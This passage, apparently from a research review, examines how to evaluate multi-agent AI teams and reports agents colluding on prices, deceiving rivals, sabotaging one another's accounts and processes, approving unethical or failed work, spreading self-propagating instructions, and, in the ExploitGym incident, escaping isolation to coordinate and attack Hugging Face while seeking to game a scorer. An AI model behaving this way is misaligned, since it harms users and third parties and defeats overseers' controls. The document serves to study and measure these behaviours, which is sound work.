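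Tran and Kiela tested the idea with four models on questions that require linking several facts. They compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs under equal limits on reasoning tokens. With a limit of 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and agents that debated one another averaged 38.0%. With a limit of 100 tokens, the single agent averaged 29.0% and the debating agents 37.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount the lower limit because it leaves too little room for useful reasoning in any design. They also found that equal limits did not lead to equal amounts of visible reasoning with Gemini 2.5 models. A single agent produced much less than the limit allowed, while a team produced more than the single agent because it made several calls.

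Prompts remain a confound even after these controls. A subagent may receive a brief such as "find the source of this question", which makes a leaked benchmark file more relevant to it than to an agent with the original question. An evaluator can test for this by giving the team's briefs to isolated agents and comparing their behaviour with that of agents that receive only the question.

### A single agent with the team's number of calls

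*Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu et al., 2026) reports a test of this kind on agents that answer questions from files, databases, documents and web pages. In the orchestrated system, a planner without tools delegates subtasks to specialist agents, and a verifier accepts each result or sends it back. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained the most from this arrangement, in which it made 4 to 16 times as many model calls per task as it did alone.

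The researchers added two versions of the single agent to find out whether those calls explained the gain. In one, the harness rejected any answer until the agent had taken at least one action, such as running code or a database query. In the other, it also rejected answers until the agent had used as many model calls as the orchestrated system had used on the same task. Accuracy on three benchmarks was as follows:

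| GPT-5.5 configuration | KramaBench | HybridDeepResearch | FDABench multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal single agent | 22% | 8% | 3% |
| Single agent that must act once | 40% | 22% | 6% |
| Single agent with the orchestrated system's calls | 38% | 25% | 6% |
| Orchestrated system | 73% | 53% | 40% |

The forced agents closed at most 37% of the gap, and requiring more calls was not clearly better than requiring one action. Sourati and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from a structure in which the planner requests evidence and the specialists have to return it, rather than from a larger budget.

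The transcripts support a narrower conclusion, because the experiment matched the number of calls but not the amount of investigation. The forced agents took an average of 1.0 to 1.2 actions per run, then repeated an answer until they had used up the required calls. On HybridDeepResearch, they used the web in 5% of runs, compared with 98% of orchestrated runs. They also cost 33% to 62% as much as the orchestrated system. If an evaluator used the same control to study leaked answers, the single agent would hardly ever search for one, and nearly all of the difference between the two systems would look like an effect of interaction.

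The form of the extra budget matters, and one that works as a control for one model may be almost useless for another. GPT-5.4, another model in the same study, does not reason before acting by default. With medium reasoning, the single agent's accuracy rose from 37% to 72% on KramaBench and from 8% to 43% on HybridDeepResearch, at about the cost of orchestration. Both scores were higher than any that GPT-5.4 achieved without reasoning, with or without orchestration. More reasoning made little difference to GPT-5.5, which, at high effort, still answered 78% of KramaBench tasks without using a tool.

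This test included no isolated agents, so it cannot separate the effect of communication from the effects of the specialists' prompts, the division of the task or the verifier's demands. It also measured accuracy rather than unexpected behaviour.

### A communicating group and independent agents by token use

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares interacting agents with independent ones. In the interacting version, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum, a virtual machine each and the same instruction to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. In the independent version, each agent searched an assigned section of code.

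With Claude Mythos Preview, the communicating group found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21, a ratio of 12.7. But the group also used more tokens, 27 million compared with 6.5 million. Per million tokens, the group found 9.9 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 3.2, which reduces the ratio to about 3.

The group also searched more widely, and about half of its findings were outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable per token within those directories. If exactly half of the group's findings were there, its rate would be about 4.9 per million tokens, or 1.5 times the independent rate, but the share is only approximate. The group's token count also includes its work elsewhere, so its rate within the core directories may be higher. The twelvefold difference becomes small or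 uncertain after accounting for tokens and search area.

Communication could help agents choose where to search. The agents in the group built tools, specialised and moved to areas where they expected to find more, and only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both their results and those of the independent agents. If the independent agents had been free to search the same code, the comparison would show whether the group's wider search came from communication or from its instructions. The same problem arises with leaked answers when a team can search the whole web but its control can search only certain sites.

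### Communication at a matched budget on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues came closer to the full design by testing independent agents as well as centralised teams, and by giving the single agent extra rounds to compensate for the teams' parallel work. The table gives average success rates. Values marked "about" are calculated from rounded percentage changes in the paper.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralised team | Centralised minus independent |
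|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | about +8 points |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | +11.2 points |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% | about +11 points |
| Workbench | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% | about +6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | +6.2 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% | −7.2 points |

On financial analysis, the independent agents achieved about 70% of the centralised team's 81% relative improvement without exchanging a message. Most of that improvement therefore came from splitting the work among several agents, and a smaller part came from the orchestrator. On PlanCraft, every team did worse than the single agent, with relative losses from 39% to 70%, but the teams that communicated lost less than the independent agents. Comparing the centralised team only with the single agent would not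 have shown this benefit of communication.

Some of the centralised team's advantage may come from having an orchestrator to compare the agents' outputs, so the last column does not isolate the effect of communication. The rows for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are weak evidence because those benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, and each result typically has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

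The paper's "error amplification" factors need similar care. Kim and colleagues estimate them from the tokens in the transcripts, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. With the single agent set at 1, the factor is 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. The ratio of failed tasks is much lower, at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the paper imply a ratio of about 1.2 for independent agents and 1.0 for centralised teams.

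The highest factor comes from the agents that never communicated, so it cannot measure errors spreading through messages between them. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the lack of any check for mistakes before the final step. In their statistical model, the factor had no significant independent effect on performance once they accounted for the other coordination measures (p = 0.658). An evaluator should not use 17.2 or 4.4 to predict how much more often a team will exploit a scorer or find a leaked answer.

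### Which decisions need the total effect

A company deciding whether to release a multi-agent team does not need to separate the effect of interaction from that of a larger budget. Its customers will use the whole team with its full budget, and an unauthorised action does the same damage whether it resulted from a message or from the fortieth search. The company needs the total rate of such actions at the budget it will deploy, and a control with a smaller budget could make the product look safer than it is. Forecasting incidents and correcting a benchmark score also require the total rate.

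Knowing how much of the increase comes from separate attempts and how much from interaction helps a developer choose a remedy instead of trying several one after another. If separate attempts explain the increase, filtering messages between agents will do little, but blocking the leaked pages or limiting searches should help. If one subagent's discovery leads others to use the same answer, restricting what the orchestrator passes on may work without reducing the budget.

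The cause of the increase also determines how far a result carries over. When the larger number of attempts explains the whole increase, repeated single-agent runs can predict what a larger team will do, at least until every risky task has shown the behaviour. A single agent with a much larger budget should then show more of the behaviour too, so testing it at a small budget would understate the risk. When interaction contributes, the evaluator has to test each new arrangement of agents. A public claim that communication makes agents behave worse needs the comparison with isolated agents, because the total effect does not separate communication from the larger budget.

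This comparison can require a very large number of questions when the behaviour is rare. In the example with rates of 0.66% for isolated agents and 0.87% for the team, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 27,500 separate questions per configuration, more than 20 times the size of BrowseComp. Evaluators can reduce the number by using only tasks where the opportunity is known to exist, for example by placing an answer key on a private copy of the web. If the rates on such tasks were 66% and 87%, about 60 questions per configuration would be enough.

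The evaluator has to choose these tasks because they contain an opportunity for the behaviour. Choosing them because an earlier run showed the behaviour would let chance events in that run bias the comparison. The resulting rates apply only to tasks with an available answer key, and a planted key may be easier to find or look more suspicious than a real leak. A smaller experiment of this kind can establish whether interaction changes the behaviour, but the ordinary benchmark is still needed to estimate how often the behaviour will occur in use.

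## How communication spreads, strengthens or suppresses a behaviour

If a team shows more of a behaviour than isolated agents with the same budget, the evaluator has to find out how its members affected one another. They may have passed on a discovery, copied one another, gone along with an assignment, lost a rule when they divided the work, or come into conflict. Each of these leaves different traces in the transcripts. Contact between agents can also make a behaviour less common.

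### Passing on a find

In the simplest case of a behaviour spreading, one agent finds a leaked answer key and tells the others. In an orchestrated team, the orchestrator passes the discovery on in its briefs. Agents without an orchestrator can use any space where they can all write, such as a message board. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) reports that agents in the ExploitGym incident shared discoveries and credentials this way.

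In a transcript, the sign that a behaviour spread through communication is that an agent uses something it never looked for. An agent that finds a key itself usually runs several searches and opens other pages first, while one that learned of the key from another agent goes straight to the address in the message. If two agents each found the key through their own searches, the discoveries were separate, even if the agents discussed the key afterwards.

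What one agent discovers does not always reach the rest of the group or change its decision. In experiments from August 2026, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two investments. Facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Similarly, a subagent that opens an answer key may never mention it, or may mention it and be outvoted.

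### An illustration of how a behaviour multiplies

The following model is an illustration and does not come from data. Suppose that each agent that adopts a behaviour reaches c others, and that each of those adopts it with probability q. One case then leads directly to R = cq further cases on average. Those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average number of cases that grow from one spontaneous case, including the original, is

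1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

In a group of 1,000 agents with a spontaneous rate of 0.24%, about 2.4 agents would start the behaviour on their own. This rate comes from the single agent on BrowseComp and is used here only as a convenient number. If c = 4 and q = 0.2, then R = 0.8, and each spontaneous case leads to an average of 5 cases, including itself, for a total of about 12. The overall rate would rise fivefold, to 1.2%, even though no agent had become more likely to start the behaviour on its own.

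| q | R | Cases per spontaneous case | Expected total among 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 | 12 |
| 0.22 | 0.88 | 8.3 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | Formula does not apply | Depends on whether an outbreak starts |

Raising q from 0.2 to 0.22 adds 8 cases, while halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 removes two-thirds of the cases. Blocking half of the messages would have the same effect as halving q, because it would reduce c from 4 to 2.

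When q = 0.3, each case produces 1.2 new ones on average, so the sum grows without limit. In a real group, growth slows and stops because more and more messages reach agents that have already adopted the behaviour. If the agents contact one another at random, a standard epidemic calculation gives an outbreak of roughly 300 of the 1,000 agents. A chain that begins with one agent still has about a 60% chance of dying out early, because the first few agents may persuade nobody. Allowing for the varying number of spontaneous cases, about 38% of such experiments would stay small and 62% would have a large outbreak, so the average number of cases across all the experiments would not be typical of either group.

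Results also vary widely below the threshold. With q = 0.2, the total averages 12 with a standard deviation of about 16, and about 9% of experiments would have no cases. An evaluator should therefore treat each connected group as one observation and repeat the whole group several times.

In the model, every agent is equally persuadable and none gives up the behaviour. The model fits a large population better than an orchestrator with three subagents, where the behaviour soon has no new agents to spread to.

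### Ideas designed to spread

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how readily agents adopt an idea and pass it on. They created instructions that gave an agent a belief or an action to perform and urged it to convert others. A language model rewrote the instructions over several generations, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best.

In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One agent had the instructions from the start and could only send direct messages. The researchers counted another agent as converted if its final memory file clearly promoted the belief. A belief in AI dominance over humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs, such as devotion to whales, generally spread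 more easily.

A second experiment used a chain of brief meetings between two agents. The harness erased the conversation after each meeting, so the idea could survive only in the agents' files. The instructions asked for actions ranging from writing a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting a user's files. The idea's spread depended on where the converted agent had stored the instructions. One of that agent's files fed directly into its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else.

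| Where the agent stored the instructions | Converted the next agent | Failed to pass them on | Next agent did not adopt them |
|---|---|---|---|
| File that feeds the system prompt | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Papadopoulos and colleagues give a threshold that matches the illustration. An idea that converts an agent with probability p tends to grow exponentially if each agent meets more than 1/p others, which is about 1.8 at a conversion rate of 55% and 5.9 at 17%. Their table also separates failure to pass on an idea from failure to adopt it. An evaluator can count the two separately as well, because warning recipients doesn't change how often agents pass on a discovery.

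These rates are a poor guide to ordinary evaluations, because the researchers had selected the instructions for their ability to spread. The same method failed to produce an idea that spread through posts on a simulated social network. The researchers also found no evidence of very successful spread on Moltbook, a real social network for agents, and they judge the risk to be real but limited at present. A leaked answer key may spread more easily, because it helps the recipient finish its own task and doesn't need persuasive text around it.

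### Influence that the messages do not reveal

*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a preference can pass between agents that never mention it. Language models have hidden associations between unrelated pieces of text. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, becomes more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal, for example, if its system prompt tells it to favour the number 613. The researchers gave the first of six agents in a chain a system prompt with this kind of instruction and told it to spread its love of the number. They then asked every agent for its favourite animal. They discarded the conversations that named the target animal, which were under 1% of the total.

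After conversations about numbers associated with lions, the first agent named the lion 427 times as often as the model's base rate, and the sixth agent 3.1 times as often. Conversations about random numbers also raised the rate, and compared with those, the increase was about 20-fold for the first agent and twofold for the sixth. Across ten animals, the effect on the sixth agent was statistically significant for only three. Much of the increase over the base rate therefore came from having any conversation about numbers, and without the random-number control it would have looked like hidden influence.

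The effect on truthfulness was small. An experiment with a chain of three agents compared numbers chosen to lower accuracy on questions about common misconceptions with numbers chosen to raise it. Average accuracy differed by 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 points for the third.

Detecting such an influence requires a controlled comparison in which only the suspected trigger changes, because reading a transcript would not reveal it. The associations are specific to a model, so they are most likely to matter in teams built from copies of one model. But the evidence comes from two small models and deliberately chosen numbers, so ordinary messages are a more plausible explanation when a team cheats more often than a single agent.

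### Copying peers

An agent copies a peer when it switches to the peer's approach after seeing it, without new evidence that the approach is better. In the transcript, the agent may give other agents' behaviour as its reason. The timing of the switch also matters, because instances of the same model often act alike without any contact.

Anthropic gives several examples of this similarity. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their copy of the code the same name. In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs chose the same title for their first story. In one run of another test, where agents had to share a limited job-processing system, they flooded it with 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117. These are individual observations rather than measured rates, and all of them could have happened without copying. If isolated agents would do the same thing,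 the similarity is an effect of separate attempts rather than interaction. Ten transcripts with the same exploit may therefore reflect a single tendency of the model.

Agents can also accept false information from a peer. Anthropic tested this with a listener that made 10 to 15 decisions per episode, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped enough for the listener to notice contradictions, but nobody told it that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy on the routing task stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better. In a team, the equivalent sign is an agent that acts on a colleague's claim, for example that the rules permit a shortcut, even though the agent's own text contains evidence against that claim.

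An experiment can show more firmly than a transcript whether one agent influenced another. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) describes a method in which researchers replace one agent's response with a biased one at a chosen round, let the other agents continue normally, and measure whether their later decisions move towards the biased response. An evaluator could similarly insert a message about an answer key and compare the result with runs without it. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) proposes separate measures for whether a stereotype first appears during interaction, whether it spreads to other agents, and whether its overall level rises over time. This avoids mistaking a behaviour that moves between agents for one that has become more common.

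*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) reports that giving agents different roles or personalities did not neutralise social bias, and that communication between the agents magnified chance deviations.

### Price collusion

Copying becomes collusion when agents keep up a behaviour because it benefits them jointly. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. All had the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they could message each other through a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public list of offers.

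If agents colluded on prices through a private channel, the transcript would contain their proposals and agreements. Agents without a private channel could still coordinate by reading their rivals' prices and adjusting their own to match, so the isolated agents in a matched-budget control must have no shared board, market or file that reveals what the others are doing. Competing sellers can also converge on a single price, so matching prices are weak evidence of collusion unless they stay well above cost.

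Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, applies similar pressures over a longer task. According to Futurism, rival agents each run a vending machine at the same location, which leads to price wars. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices. Inc. reports Andon Labs' finding that the model also deceived other players and took concerning actions more often than earlier models. The benchmark's instructions tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, which encourages ruthlessness.

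Later models behaved differently under similar pressure. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that declined to collude, apparently to avoid punishment within the simulation, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had appealed to ethics. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, also from Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5 would lie and collude but would not commit insurance fraud. Andon Labs speculates that the model may avoid what is easy to detect rather than what does the most harm. These differences show that the choice of model matters in such a market, but they don't identify which part of its training was responsible, because many things change between releases.

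### Deferring to assigned work

An agent may carry out its part of a plan despite having reservations, because a manager assigned the work or because a colleague seems responsible for the decision. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern when comparing groups and individuals on 12 tasks.

In ten tasks, a consultancy had to solve a business problem, such as increasing a bank's loan profits. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US regulators had alleged unlawful conduct. In the group version, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails until one of them wrote the proposal. In the other two tasks, a software team had to build a news recommender or a treatment policy for patients who might have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In both software tasks, the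 commercially better solution did more harm. The researchers ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups scored higher than single agents on the business goals and lower on ethics. For the consultancy, a language model graded ethics from 1 to 7 against the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused the task more often, but it was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Human raters who did not know which system had written a proposal also rated the groups' proposals less ethical. On a scale from 0 to 1, the groups' proposals averaged 0.38, compared with 0.72 for those of single agents.

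The emails show one way the gap arose. When some agents refused to take part or raised ethical concerns, their colleagues ignored the messages, stopped writing to them and continued without them. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague for approval. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the proposal without comment.

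Deference appears as a difference between what an agent thinks or does alone and what it accepts from others. The agent may object in its reasoning but not in its messages, or it may approve work that conflicts with its own. If it does object in a message, the reviewer should check who replied and whether the agent received any further messages. Based on their reading of selected transcripts, Shen and colleagues suggest that each agent assumes someone else is responsible for ethics, but they did not test this separately.

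The study measures the total effect of using a group. The single coding agents had more iterations to compensate for their larger task, but the study did not test isolated agents with the group's budget. The gap depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 had a similarly large gap, while GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a group.

### Losing a rule when the task is split

A subagent that never learns of a rule can behave badly without deferring to anyone. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs such as financial projections did not. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for unverified sources, while 37 of 50 software teams relied on a language model alone.

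In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much information is lost when one agent relays it to another. Their benchmark divides each task among a planner, which reads the full requirements, an executor, which does the work from a brief, and a verifier, which checks the result. Operating-system permissions prevent each agent from doing another's job. The researchers traced essential terms from the requirements through 792 runs. On average, only 21% of the terms the planner passed on reappeared in the executor's commands and their results. The true loss is smaller, because an executor can follow a requirement without repeating its words.

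To see whether splitting the task caused a failure, the reviewer should compare the original task with the brief each subagent received. If the original had a rule against using published solutions but none of the briefs included it, the subagents could not have followed it. If a subagent's brief included the rule and the subagent ignored it, the split did not cause the failure. The reviewer can confirm the cause by adding the rule to every brief and repeating the runs.

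Splitting the work between agents can also hide the behaviour from the reviewer. When an orchestrator combines two subagents' findings to look up an answer, only the orchestrator's transcript shows the shortcut.

### Conflict between incompatible goals

Anthropic gave three instances of the same Claude model contradictory instructions. Each had its own virtual machine and had to translate a program on a fourth machine from Python into a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic observed them for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

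Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rival processes, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. The conflicts ended when one agent locked the others out, when all but one gave up, or when all three agreed to a truce.

Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Mythos 5 agents often locked out their rivals before making peace, and an evaluator who looked only at how the runs ended would miss this aggression. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the dispute with a performance contest between the three languages, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions.

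Conflict between agents is easier to see in a transcript than deference or copying. Signs of it include an agent running commands against another's account, process or files, describing the other as hostile, or giving its own script a misleading name. The reviewer should also compare the agents' instructions, since the conflict may arise because the evaluator gave them incompatible ones.

A single agent with one of these instructions has no rival to sabotage, so its rate of this behaviour is zero and the amplification ratio is undefined. A better control would be a single agent facing an ordinary automatic process that keeps reversing its work. The comparison would show whether the agent reacts to rivals in particular or to anything that undoes its work.

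### Reviewers who catch a behaviour or approve it

A second agent that checks the work could make unwanted behaviour rarer. When Kim, Kim and colleagues compared verifiers' decisions with an automatic grader's, however, the verifiers had approved 49.4% of the 1,083 submissions that the grader failed (95% confidence interval 45.9% to 52.9%). They were better at recognising good work, rejecting less than 19% of the submissions that the grader passed.

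The rate of wrongful approval ranged across models from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. If runs in which the verifier gave no verdict count as rejections, the rate falls from 49.4% to 22.3%. On a subset of tasks that the researchers had audited, the rate was 38.7%.

Three patterns recurred in the transcripts of wrongful approvals. Some verifiers approved a submission without opening the evidence, some repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete, and some tried to edit the work instead of judging it. For each approval, a reviewer can check which files the verifier opened and whether it ran any tests of its own.

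It is unclear whether adding a verifier improves a team's results. In TeamBench runs with Gemini 3 Flash on 155 tasks, removing the verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed other TeamBench runs, with six models on 28 tasks, and found that removing the verifier lowered the share of complete passes by 11 to 12 points. The two analyses differ in models, tasks and measure of success.

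The same reanalysis shows how a scoring rule can create an apparent advantage for teams. Under the default grader, teams passed 35.4% of the time and fully informed single agents 15.9%. Much of the difference arose because single agents often failed to write the final sign-off, which is normally the verifier's job. When runs that lacked only the sign-off counted as passes, teams passed 36.0% of the time and single agents 31.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

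TeamBench measured whether verifiers catch failed work, but an unintended solution often passes the scorer. A verifier that checks only whether an answer is correct will approve one copied from a leaked answer key. To catch the copying, the verifier needs to see how the executor obtained the answer and needs an instruction to reject leaked sources. Shen and colleagues report that simple review-based measures did not close the ethics gap between groups and single agents.

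An orchestrator could plausibly also suppress a behaviour by leaving a discovery out of its next brief. A brief that omits details could leave out the address of an answer key as easily as it leaves out a rule. None of these experiments counted how many leaked answers an orchestrator dropped.

### Designs that damp a behaviour

The clearest evidence of damping comes from the experiments on ideas designed to spread.

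| Design | Result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A short warning about self-spreading ideas in the system prompt | Papadopoulos and colleagues found near-total immunity, even when they optimised the ideas against the warning. Some warned agents persuaded the sender to delete the idea. | Strong for this threat, but from one group working mainly with two models |
| Presenting messages as coming from a social network | Agents trusted the messages less and adopted the ideas much less often. | Moderate, from the same experiments |
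| Giving each agent a task of its own | Converted agents often became absorbed in the task and forgot to pass the idea on. | Moderate, and the protection depends on distraction |
| Fewer direct connections | Ideas spread poorly when they had to pass through an intermediate agent. | Moderate, because the researchers had optimised the ideas for a fully connected team |
| Preventing agents from editing their own system prompt | Ideas stored elsewhere converted 17% of agents instead of 55%. | Indirect, because the agents chose where to store them |
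| Enforcing roles with permissions instead of prompts | Kim, Kim and colleagues counted 72 attempts by verifiers to edit the work, compared with 256. | Good for this behaviour, but pass rates did not differ significantly |

Using a newer model sometimes narrows the gap in ethics scores between groups and single agents. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the groups' shortfall, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task it stayed at 0.142 because single agents and groups improved equally. A developer who tested only the consultancy would have concluded that the new model had solved the problem.

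No design in the table has been tested with leaked answer keys. The warning is the easiest to try, since it needs only a sentence or two. An evaluator could run the same team with and without a warning against using or passing on published solutions. If the team that customers will use does not have the warning, the main result should come from the runs without it.

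## Checking that separate runs stayed separate

The comparisons described so far assume that runs cannot affect one another. Interference between runs can turn the isolated agents in a matched-budget control into a second team, which may hide the effect of communication. Interference also makes a result look more precise than it is.

### How contact reduces the information in a sample

An evaluator who does n independent runs and records whether each one shows a behaviour can estimate its rate with a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single run. Connected runs tend to turn out alike. If the runs fall into equal groups of m, and any two runs in the same group have a correlation of ρ, each such pair adds a covariance of ρσ² to the total. The variance of the estimate then grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The same precision would come from a smaller number of independent runs,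 the effective sample size:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0, the results of any two runs in a group are independent, and at a correlation of 1, all runs in the group have the same result. If a behaviour has an average rate of p and the correlation is ρ, then once one run has shown the behaviour, any other run in the group will show it with probability p + ρ(1 − p). With a rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.1, that probability is 19% instead of 10%.

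Even this modest correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size of a large group. If 1,200 agents are all in contact, n and m are both 1,200, and the effective sample size is 1,200 / (1 + 1,199 × 0.1), or 9.9. The 1,200 runs therefore provide about as much information as 10 independent ones. For a behaviour that occurs in half of the runs, the 95% margin of error is about 31 percentage points instead of 3. Adding more agents to the group would hardly help, because the group's effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

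A small group of connected runs can also greatly reduce the effective sample size of a large evaluation. Suppose that an evaluator starts 20,000 runs, that 1,200 of them (6%) come into contact with each other and their results have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, and that the rest stay independent. The effective sample size of the whole set is then about 2,400, almost 90% lower than if every run had stayed independent.

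Runs can be correlated without any contact, for example because they attempt the same question, and averaging by question deals with that. Interference between runs also changes the average itself, which wider error bars cannot fix. If the agents are connected, the evaluator measures how often connected agents behave in a certain way, even if the goal was to find the rate for agents working alone.

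### The ExploitGym incident

The best-documented case of interference took place at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cyber tasks, on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and on an internal research model that it did not plan to release. Each task names a software vulnerability that the agent must exploit to obtain a flag. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full ability.

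OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. But they shared a service for installing software, which agents used to leave messages for one another. Some agents also reached the internet.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used the messages and about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what followed. Two of the three work for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal model and the rest on GPT-5.6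 Sol.

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted, and many more joined when OpenAI launched further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July. The agents also began to divide up work. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. The results of such runs cannot count as separate observations. However, the agents were not all equally connected, and nobody has estimated the correlation between them, so the figure of 10 independent runs is only an illustration.

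The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning more about the scorer, and less to find answer keys. Within hours they had worked out how to obtain the flags without exploiting the intended vulnerability, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The two groups overlap, and the researchers did not have time to check the labels closely.

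The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag they already had. An evaluator who looked only for suspicious changes in the score might therefore have missed the attack.

Contact between runs had begun well before this evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on 12 May left a note on the shared service asking others for a missing file, and such notes grew into a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using a message board during an evaluation and decided that the run did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the board, and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents had built a new board by the next day.

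Replacing the service could not undo what the internal model had learned, because OpenAI had trained it while the earlier board existed. OpenAI also trains its models to work in teams through an official collaboration tool. It believes this training led the model to look for other agents even in tasks without the tool. In one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious forms of it, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. If OpenAI is right, training a model for multi-agent work can make its single-agent evaluations harder to keep separate.

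### The part played by impossible tasks

Many of the agents that looked for help had a task they could not complete. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents spent considerably more time discussing extremely difficult tasks than other tasks. OpenAI's technical report gives the underlying figures. No model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The 93% is a share of tasks, not of messages or time, so a task that agents mentioned once counts as much as one they discussed for days.

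Even so, the 198 unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, and the 700 that some model had solved accounted for only 7%. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed. Because there were only 198 unsolved tasks, the agents can have discussed at most about 15 solved ones.

A task that no model has solved may still be possible. An ExploitGym task is "impossible" if the named vulnerability cannot be used to obtain the flag, which is hard to establish for real software. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible in this sense, and abstatisticalconsulting's *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* gives the same range. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models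 obtained some flags by other routes and OpenAI's scorer accepted them. In the second case, some of the 700 "solved" tasks would be impossible, and the benchmark would have overstated what the models could do.

Impossible tasks probably contributed to the incident by making agents search more widely. An agent that cannot solve its task has a reason to keep examining everything within reach, including a service it shares with other agents. One agent's reasoning showed both this pressure and the influence of the group: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The first notes in May similarly arose from training tasks that depended on files the agents could not reach.

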